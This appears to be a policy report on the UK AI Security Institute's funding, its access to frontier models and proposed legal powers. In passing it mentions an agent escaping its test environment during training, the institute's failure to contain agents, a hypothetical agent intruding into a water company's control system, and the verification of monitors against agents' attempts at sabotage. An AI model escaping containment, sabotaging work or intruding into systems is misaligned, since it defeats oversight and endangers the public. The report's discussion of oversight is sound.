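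Tests of a finished model don't reveal some facts, such as whether an agent escaped from its test environment during training. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan what reporting requirements covered incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

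If the institute finds a dangerous ability but the developer considers the risk acceptable, the developer decides what to do. The institute can warn ministers or publish its findings, and bad publicity may change the developer's mind.

More money can make cooperation more attractive to developers. They get free testing from specialists who are hard to hire, and a larger team can return results before a launch date. But a company may still put a competitor's timetable or its own government's wishes first.

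### The record of voluntary access

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers and governments agreed that AI models should be tested before release. By May 2024 the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In its last report before the 2024 election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access, according to Wired-Gov's summary, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Naming a company is about the only penalty available when the promise has no legal force.

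By March 2026 the institute had access agreements with the major developers, but it lost early access to some models that September. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

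The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US President. An American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy covered every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives the narrower reason that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A policy for every model would delay the institute each time, but a security review could get quicker with practice.

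The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) explained that American developers could again give the institute early access without defying their government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter.

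| Date | Event | Access |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Developers agree to testing before release | Promised |
| May 2024 | MPs report that the institute cannot reach some models | Refused or not granted |
| By March 2026 | The institute has agreements with the major developers | Granted |
| September 2026 | Anthropic does not submit a model | Withheld |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI release three models, reportedly without giving them to the institute first | Delayed at the White House's request |
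| 11 October 2026 | The Telegraph reports the American reversal | Allowed again |
| 1 December 2026 | The institute publishes tests of OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off | Granted |

The reversal came too late for pre-deployment testing of the three models, which by 11 October had been on the market for 19 days. The institute did continue some of its work on American models despite the interruption, and published its study of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September.

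A legal power might have secured access to the models that developers withheld in 2024. In September 2026, however, it would have made the companies choose between a British order and an American request, and they would probably have followed their own government. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the White House was already deciding in July which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A British law cannot override those decisions, so ministers also need an understanding with Washington.

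### The government's case for expertise first

In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued that protecting people also requires "institutions with deep expertise". Eleven days later he told a BBC podcast that the priority was "building capability and capacity in the state", not simply "pulling the lever of regulation" (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister hints at Budget measures as UK weighs tougher tech rules*).

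The £120 million fits this approach, and ministers have not ruled out legislation. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Koopman reported a month later that ministers were considering whether to make companies report serious incidents caused by autonomous AI, and whether to strengthen the state's powers to test advanced models ahead of their release.

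A right to inspect is of little use to an inspector who can't interpret the results, so building expertise early makes sense. But the institute has been doing so for three years, and ministers have not explained how much more expertise it needs before they would legislate, or what would make a law "necessary". The factory inspectors whom Narayan cited as a model had both expertise and a right of entry from the start.

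In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, a speaker pressed the government on the same point (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker said the government was legislating on cyber security across many sectors but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety, and attributed the hesitation to a fear of holding back growth.

### Calls for binding duties

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, proposed a much broader law on 14 September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covers discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy. The committee wants an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for the companies that develop AI as well as those that use it (Rijo, 2026, *UK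 government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*).

Such a regulator would differ from the AI Security Institute in its work as well as its powers. The institute stopped working on bias in 2025, and its specialists in hacking or biology would not be the obvious people to investigate an unfair recruitment system. Parliament could create the human rights regulator without giving the institute a right to see unreleased models.

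Other peers want emergency powers, known as an "AI kill switch", to shut down dangerous systems. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the objection that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. If a model runs in an American data centre, British ministers could block the service to British users but could not switch the model off. Blocking it might also disrupt hospitals or banks that depend on it.

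### The Byrne committee's report

Byrne's committee opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then heard from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from the institute and senior officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's notice of the inquiry, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), quotes Byrne as saying that companies must not be free "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

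In its report of 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise. The committee credited the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and recommended that the government protect and strengthen both. It also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

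The committee found ten gaps in the British framework and made recommendations on each. The right-hand column below is this report's assessment, not the committee's, of how far a larger budget for the institute could help.

| Gap | What more money could do |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Pay for research on thresholds, which ministers would still have to set |
| No statutory power to obtain models | Nothing directly |
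| No independent verification of safety claims | Pay for the verifiers, but not secure their entry |
| Weak controls on training and internal use | Develop better methods, which companies could ignore |
| No required safety evidence before release | Nothing directly |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Pay for analysis of the incidents that companies disclose |
| No power to restrict or stop a release | Nothing |
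| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Pay for research on safer open-weight models |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Nothing |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

More money could narrow half of these gaps but would close none of them. The third gap shows why money has to come with legal powers, since verifiers need both salaries and access.

The committee wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to use research to decide which risks are acceptable. It did not propose leaving that decision to the institute alone. It suggested that five approaches may be needed together: targeted laws, a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

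Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, which complicates all the domestic measures. The committee acknowledged that this puts these companies outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a company might then sell it elsewhere first.

### Whether powers would cost the institute its access

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, makes this argument about British users. She writes that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding and repairing software flaws, and that regulatory friction already delays these models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US.

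Those figures do not support a strong claim about AI laws. Britain had no dedicated AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7 per cent. The EU does have one, but its data protection and competition rules could also explain the extra four percentage points. Even if the AI law caused the whole difference, it would affect four releases in every hundred, though that could matter a good deal if they were the most capable models.

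The greater worry for the institute is that legal powers could reduce the quality of its access. A company that now lends it a model without safeguards might supply only what the law requires once access becomes compulsory. The company's engineers may also be less frank about a weakness with an inspector who can penalise them than with a research partner.

Parliament could give the powers to a separate regulator and let the institute continue as a research body. This would only partly help, because companies would expect the regulator to ask for the institute's findings. Parliament could also limit the powers to cases where a developer has refused a reasonable request, so that companies that already cooperate would notice little change.

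### Whether the institute is too close to the companies

Other critics think the institute already has too much reason to please developers. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), recommended stronger governance and transparency measures in the institute and its parent department.

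The institute depends on AI companies for the models it studies, and one of them, Anthropic, is a partner in its alignment fund. People also move between government and the industry. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the research funder ARIA. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". The complaint concerned ARIA, but the institute recruits from the same small group of experts.

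The institute does publish findings that no developer would choose to advertise. It has reported getting past the safeguards of every system it tested, and it disclosed its own failure to contain agents in August. But readers can't tell from its published reports what it agreed to leave out. According to a transcript he published, Byrne told the Prime Minister on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the published evidence from an evaluator, which he did not name, about its use of AI to keep AI safe.

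Critics who fear that AI companies will capture the institute have a good reason to support statutory access, because a legal right to test models would make the institute less dependent on the companies' goodwill. But bodies with legal powers can be captured too. A simpler protection would be for the institute to publish, for each model, when it received the model, what it asked for and did not get, and whether the developer requested changes to the report.

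### What businesses want

Access to unreleased models is a distant concern for most businesses. *Autumn Budget 2026* (Callegari, 2026) collected technology companies' reactions the day after the Budget. Nik Kairinos, chief executive of RAIDS AI, welcomed the security funding but wanted "clear guidelines" for businesses because, he said, companies had adopted AI faster than they had learned to govern it. He recommended recording what AI systems do, monitoring them continuously and having humans oversee agents.

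The institute's work on technical standards could eventually supply some of this guidance, but it concentrates on the companies that build frontier models. A retailer that wants to know how to supervise a customer-service agent needs something much simpler. Firms can also ignore guidance, so a business that follows it may bear costs that a careless competitor avoids. This is one reason some responsible companies may prefer a binding rule.

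### The Prime Minister's four principles

Burnham set out four principles on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He had just read from the institute's warning letter. In the transcript and in the account from the Prime Minister's Office, the principles are:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
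- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good:** developers keep powerful models out of the hands of bad actors, while society gets the greatest benefit from them.

Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report. Transparency and verification closely match two of the ten gaps the report identified. But the principles do not include the committee's most coercive ideas, a power to stop a release and a legal right to obtain models.

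For now Burnham is relying on persuasion. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

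He told MPs that leading developers thought intervention was needed. If that is right, some of them might accept a binding rule that also covered their competitors, though a company that supports such a rule in principle could still oppose the one Parliament writes.

### What independent verification would require

Checking a safety claim takes more than running a model. Suppose a developer claims its monitor catches 99 per cent of an agent's attempts to sabotage its work. A monitor with a true rate of exactly 99 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching 300 attempts in a row. A verifier would therefore need about 300 trials without a miss to be reasonably confident that the monitor was at least that good.

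Those trials would use only $15,000 of computing at $50 each, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest Zero Energy run. Access is harder to get, because the verifier would need the unreleased model and the monitor as the company really runs it. It would also have to choose the trials without warning the developer, and would need past incident records to check whether the trials resembled real failures. If the claim turned out to be false, the verifier could not tell anyone else without a right to publish.

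Burnham did not say whether the institute would employ the verifiers who might work inside the laboratories. If it sent 20 of its own specialists, they would be a fifth of a technical staff of 100. They would need to be replaced from time to time, because people who spend years inside a company may start to share its assumptions. They could also end up checking safeguards that the institute had helped the developer design.

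Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute help set requirements for testing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service certify those that meet them, which would ease some of these problems. They warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, and acknowledge that widening its mandate to include this role would need a political decision. Using private firms would also have a weakness, because a developer that pays its verifier can hire a more lenient one next time. Like the institute, these firms would depend on developers granting access voluntarily unless the law required it.

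### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The main legal route open in late 2026 was a bill to update Britain's cyber security rules. It covers essential services such as energy, water and health, and adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulated organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both the regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre would receive these reports.

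The duty would also cover significant incidents that compromised a system's security without immediately disrupting a service. For example, if an AI agent entered a water company's control system and staff removed it before the supply failed, the company would still have to report the intrusion.

The government began to add AI measures in October. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported planned changes to legislation and a new incident response on 13 October. Six days later, the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. After consultation with industry, ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation, which they make under an Act.

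Smith interprets the new clause much more broadly. On her reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refused. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. She also objected that the government had introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine them.

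Even on this reading, the bill would not give the institute everything it lacks. As a cyber security law, it is a poor basis for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A model still in development has no customers. Ministers might have power over its developer through an older product, but the secondary legislation would have to specify whether they could then demand access to the new model. Smith describes powers for the government, which might give them to a regulator instead of the institute.

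The bill was close to becoming law at the start of December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can receive royal assent. Because of the consultation and secondary legislation, the AI provisions are unlikely to bind a developer until well into 2027.

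On 16 November the Lords' National Resilience Committee urged ministers to widen the bill's scope and make sure regulators had enough resources to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The bill does not cover government services, but after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover them.

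### Where the positions part

Ministers and their critics agree that the institute needs expertise, but they disagree partly about what limits its work now. The institute could help to settle this by publishing how many models developers offered it and how many it had to decline. The £120 million addresses the immediate problem if the institute turns models away because it lacks staff, but hiring more specialists will not help if its current ones are waiting for models.

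Ministers and critics also disagree about how long voluntary access will last. The Zero Energy tests support the ministers, because OpenAI provided versions that no law required it to share. The refusals in 2024 and the interruption in 2026 support the critics. The next few major releases will be better evidence if the institute discloses whether it received each model before the public did, and how long before.

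It is harder to test whether compulsion would make companies less open. The closest comparison is the EU, whose AI Office enforces a law on the same developers. If the AI Office receives models as early as the British institute does, and with their safeguards off, the fear that compulsion would damage trust will look exaggerated. If it receives only formal documents, ministers will have a good reason to keep the institute separate from any regulator.

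If the institute considers a model too dangerous to release and its developer disagrees, the developer currently decides. Byrne's committee wants the government to decide, and Narayan has said that democracy must "assert power rather than leave it to the tech bros and oligarchs". Evidence cannot settle who should decide, but until Parliament gives someone the power to stop a release, the institute can only advise against it.

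## Checking later whether the money was spent and what it achieved

The first official document that could show some of the £120 million in a department's budget is due in February or March 2027. Accounts for the first full year of the increase will probably not appear until July 2028. Until then, an MP's written question is the quickest way to find out how ministers have divided the sum between years.

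### The documents, in date order

| When | Document | What to look for | What a missing figure may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any week Parliament sits | Written answer from a minister | The £120 million by year, split into resource and capital | Ministers have not decided, or will not disclose it |
| February or March 2027 | Cabinet Office Supplementary Estimate for 2026-27 | The budget transferred from DSIT, and any new money | The new money starts in April 2027 |
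| May 2027 | Cabinet Office Main Estimate for 2027-28 | A budget above the planned £60 million | The institute shares a heading with other work |
| 2027, no date yet | Spending Review | The institute's budget once the extra money ends | The Cabinet Office has still to divide its total |
| About July each year | Annual report and accounts | Actual spending and staff numbers | The institute's spending is inside a larger total |
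| No fixed date | National Audit Office report | Whether the spending was good value | The auditors have not studied the institute |

These dates follow recent practice. UK Parliament's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee* lists DSIT's memoranda on its Supplementary Estimates, dated 6 March 2024 and 28 February 2025. The next, DSIT's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Supplementary Estimates Memoranda 2025-26* (2026), followed on 11 February 2026. Main Estimates usually come in May, and DSIT (2026) published its latest Main Estimates memorandum on GOV.UK on 27 May. In 2024, an election year, DSIT (2024) did not publish its memorandum until 14 August.

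The Supplementary Estimate of early 2027 will probably show the institute's change of department. When DSIT took over government cyber security teams from the Cabinet Office in June 2025, their budget followed in the next Supplementary Estimate, eight months later. The institute moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. If its budget follows in the same way, most of the increase in the Cabinet Office's figures will be existing funding transferred from DSIT.

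The Main Estimate for 2027-28 is a better test, because it should cover the first full year of the increase. However, the institute may no longer have its own line. DSIT listed it separately in a table of research spending that the Commons science committee had requested, and described the table as context, not a firm commitment. The Cabinet Office's memoranda go to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (Beyond the Vote, *Main Estimates Memoranda 2026-27*, 2026), which could ask for the same table.

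Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported that peers pressed ministers to clarify AI and science funding in July, soon after Burnham abolished DSIT. A written question is a better way to get figures than a debate because officials have time to find them. A useful question would ask how much the institute will receive in each financial year, how much of that is capital, and how much the Treasury has added to the Cabinet Office's total. If an MP asks only whether the government remains committed to the £120 million, the minister can say yes without giving any figures.

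The 2027 Spending Review will matter most for what happens after the extra money ends. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury has warned that some departments will face real-terms cuts (PoliticsHome, *Treasury Minister Warns Some Departments Face Real-Terms Cuts At Spending Review*, 2026), and the Chancellor has given a similar warning (Wingate and Lithgow, *Healey warns of more 'hard decisions' and departmental spending cuts*, 2026). DSIT may not publish the institute's budget on the day of the review. After the 2025 review, it took four months to publish the institute's yearly budgets.

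Annual reports come later but show actual spending. DSIT published its report for 2025-26 on 14 July 2026, three and a half months after the financial year ended. The report for 2026-27 will include little or none of the new money.

A clean audit of the accounts by the National Audit Office (NAO) means that the figures are reliable and that Parliament authorised the spending. The audit doesn't assess how well the institute tested models. The NAO examines value for money in separate studies, on subjects it chooses, and lists forthcoming studies on its website. Its *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026) covers DSIT's successor, but the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

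### How an added sum appears in a memorandum

The increase may take months to appear in DSIT's spending plans, as happened with AI Exemplars, a programme that tests uses of AI in public services. The government announced the programme's funding on 26 March 2025, and the £40.5 million left after the Barnett deduction appeared almost eleven months later in DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*. By then DSIT had renamed the programme AI Frontiers, so searching later documents for only the old name may miss it.

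DSIT included the programme under the heading "Modernising and reforming the work of the Government Functions". The resource budget under that heading rose by £152.8 million, from £192.3 million to £345.1 million. But £108.6 million of the rise was for depreciation, an accounting charge for assets losing value over time. Anyone who took the whole rise as money for the programme would have overstated it almost fourfold.

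The same memorandum put the institute's research budget for 2025-26 at £69.0 million, £3.0 million more than planned. DSIT explained only changes of more than 10 per cent in that table, so it gave no reason for this 4.5 per cent rise. Under the same rule, the Cabinet Office could cut a £100 million budget by £9 million without explaining why.

DSIT also recorded no research spending by the institute in 2024-25, saying that the institute was set up at the start of 2025-26. But the institute was already testing models in 2024-25, so DSIT probably counted that spending under another heading. A zero in the Cabinet Office's first table could likewise mean that the institute had no separate line the year before.

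### How a promised sum shrinks or disappears

Ministers can keep a promised total but spread it over more years. In June 2025 they announced up to £500 million for local innovation partnerships, but only £410 million fell within the four years of the Spending Review, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). If the institute's £120 million covered five years instead of three, the increase would be £24 million a year instead of £40 million. The sign of such a change would be a smaller rise than expected in the Main Estimate while ministers kept citing the full £120 million.

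Underspending is harder to spot during the year. If a department expects to underspend, the Treasury may let it use Budget Exchange to give up money in one year and get it back later. In 2025-26 DSIT used this arrangement to move £180.0 million for European Union programmes into later years. If the department notices too late, it may lose the money, and the only sign may be actual spending (the outturn) below the final budget.

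A late payment can also look like growth. The Met Office's research budget for 2025-26 was £94.3 million, or 35 per cent, higher than its spending the year before. Almost all of the increase came from a £95 million supercomputer payment that had been delayed from the previous year. If the institute delays a large computing purchase, its spending will seem to fall and then jump.

A budget can also shrink because money moves to another body. The Office for Life Sciences, a government unit that supports medical research and industry, began 2025-26 with a planned research budget of £129 million and ended with £22.3 million. DSIT had transferred £43.1 million to the health department and the Scottish and Welsh governments, and the rest of the difference to the research funder UKRI to run programmes. The institute's budget could shrink in the same way if UKRI took over its grants.

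A ring fence is a Treasury rule that stops a department from using savings in one budget to cover extra costs in another without permission. In 2025-26 DSIT's ring fences covered depreciation and financial transactions such as loans and share purchases, but not the institute. If the Cabinet Office's next memorandum lists a ring fence for the £120 million, the money will be much less likely to be spent on something else.

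A cut to the baseline is the easiest loss to miss, because the government can deliver the full increase while cutting the budget it was added to. *The Budget* (Coe, 2026) explains that Healey made such a cut in October, reducing departments' capital budgets by a further 1 per cent from 2027-28 to 2029-30, on top of a 1 per cent cut that followed June's Defence Investment Plan. Two per cent of the institute's planned £60 million is only £1.2 million a year, but a department need not spread a cut evenly across the bodies it funds. If the Cabinet Office took £10 million a year from the institute's baseline, an increase of £40 million would raise its budget to £90 million instead of £100 million.

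The change of department makes the spending harder to track because officials often revise earlier years' figures to match the new structure. DSIT did this in 2025-26 after it took on the cyber security teams. Anyone comparing two years should therefore take both figures from the same document, or at least check whether the older figure has changed.

Adding up the institute's accounts for the four years to March 2030 avoids most of these difficulties. With the increase, the institute should receive £360 million over those years, however ministers divide the new money between them. An even share of the two capital cuts would remove about £4 million from the baseline, and a Barnett deduction could remove another £4 million from the increase. If the total is much less than £350 million, the institute has underspent, or ministers have delayed, moved or cut some of the money.

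### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In its March 2023 Budget, the Conservative government promised about £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and a network of AI computers for researchers. An exascale machine can perform a billion billion calculations a second. In October 2023, ministers chose the University of Edinburgh to host it, and the university spent £31 million on a building.

In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the machine, by then an £800 million commitment. It said its predecessor had promised the money without including it in the department's budget. In June 2025 Reeves revived the project in the Spending Review with up to £750 million, 6 per cent less in cash terms than the earlier commitment.

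Announcing the money in a Budget was therefore not enough to secure it in 2023. The institute is better placed in one respect, because DSIT had already published a yearly plan for its £60 million baseline. The £120 million will have similar backing once the Cabinet Office includes it in yearly budgets. But a cut to the institute would attract less attention than the loss of a supercomputer, because it might only leave some posts empty.

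Even when a total is protected, the budgets within it can be disappointing. After the 2025 review, John Womersley, a former head of one of Britain's research councils, warned in Times Higher Education that the large headline figures would not mean generous budgets in many areas, and that this would become clear only over the following months.

### Measuring what the institute achieves

Accounts can show that the institute spent £100 million in a year, but not whether AI became safer as a result. HM Treasury attached no targets to the increase. DSIT's memorandum for 2025-26 listed eleven measures of the department's performance, and the only one for trust in technology was the share of adults who had recently seen potentially harmful content online. The institute could do excellent work without changing that figure.

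In a December 2025 letter to Onwurah, Kendall (2025), then the science secretary, wrote that the benefits of investment in technology can take years or decades to appear. She suggested patents, publications, citations and private investment as possible measures for research programmes. Citations might capture some of the institute's research, but none of these measures would necessarily change if a developer quietly fixed a safeguard after a warning from the institute.

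Outsiders can use other measures, provided they also record them for 2026-27, before most of the new money arrives. The most direct is the share of major models that the institute tests before release. DSIT's count of more than 30 models tested does not give this share, because it omits how many models companies released. If developers release 12 major models in a year, and they or the institute confirm early testing of nine, the share is at least 75 per cent, but it could be 100 per cent if the other three were tested in secret. People will also disagree about which models are major, and a two-day check counts the same as a two-month study. A fall in the share may reflect a decision in Washington, as in September 2026, rather than a failure by the institute.

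The time between the institute getting access to a model and reporting on it would show whether extra staff make the institute faster. The median is better than the average, which one very difficult model could distort. The institute rarely publishes the date it receives a model, so outsiders may have to count from the public release. That could be misleading, because the developer may have received the findings privately weeks earlier. The institute could also shorten the time it takes by testing less thoroughly.

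Counting the findings that led a developer to change something comes closer to measuring what testing is for. The best evidence would be both the institute and the developer confirming that a particular fix followed a particular finding, although the developer might have found the problem itself. The count also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a dangerous one, and it could fall because models had become safer. The institute should therefore report how serious the flaws were and how many tests it ran.

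Technical standards can be judged by whether others use them. Standards bodies publish their texts, and other countries' institutes usually describe their methods, so outsiders can check for adoption without the institute's help. But formal standards take years, so this money will probably produce few before 2030. A company can also endorse a standard and apply it badly. Downloads of the institute's free software are quicker to count but show little about how people use it.

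The number of posts filled will be available soonest. If the institute has money for 240 technical staff and employs 180, a quarter of the posts are empty and the increase cannot yet have had its full effect. The phrase "more than 100 technical staff" in DSIT's last annual report is too vague for this calculation. An MP could ask how many posts are funded, how many are filled and how many people left during the year. The number of filled posts measures spending more than results, because it does not show how good the recruits are.

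Confidentiality weakens all of these measures except perhaps the last. The institute cannot publish an unfixed flaw without helping attackers, and developers share models on condition that the institute protects their secrets. Ministers also decide when some of its advice becomes public. Burnham told MPs he would publish the directors' November letter the day after it reached him, according to the transcript from Byrne, but he could have kept it private.

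The institute could publish yearly totals for models requested, models received, serious flaws reported and flaws repaired. The National Audit Office, which has a legal right to see departments' documents, could check these totals against the institute's confidential records. Readers would still have to trust the institute's judgement of which flaws were serious.
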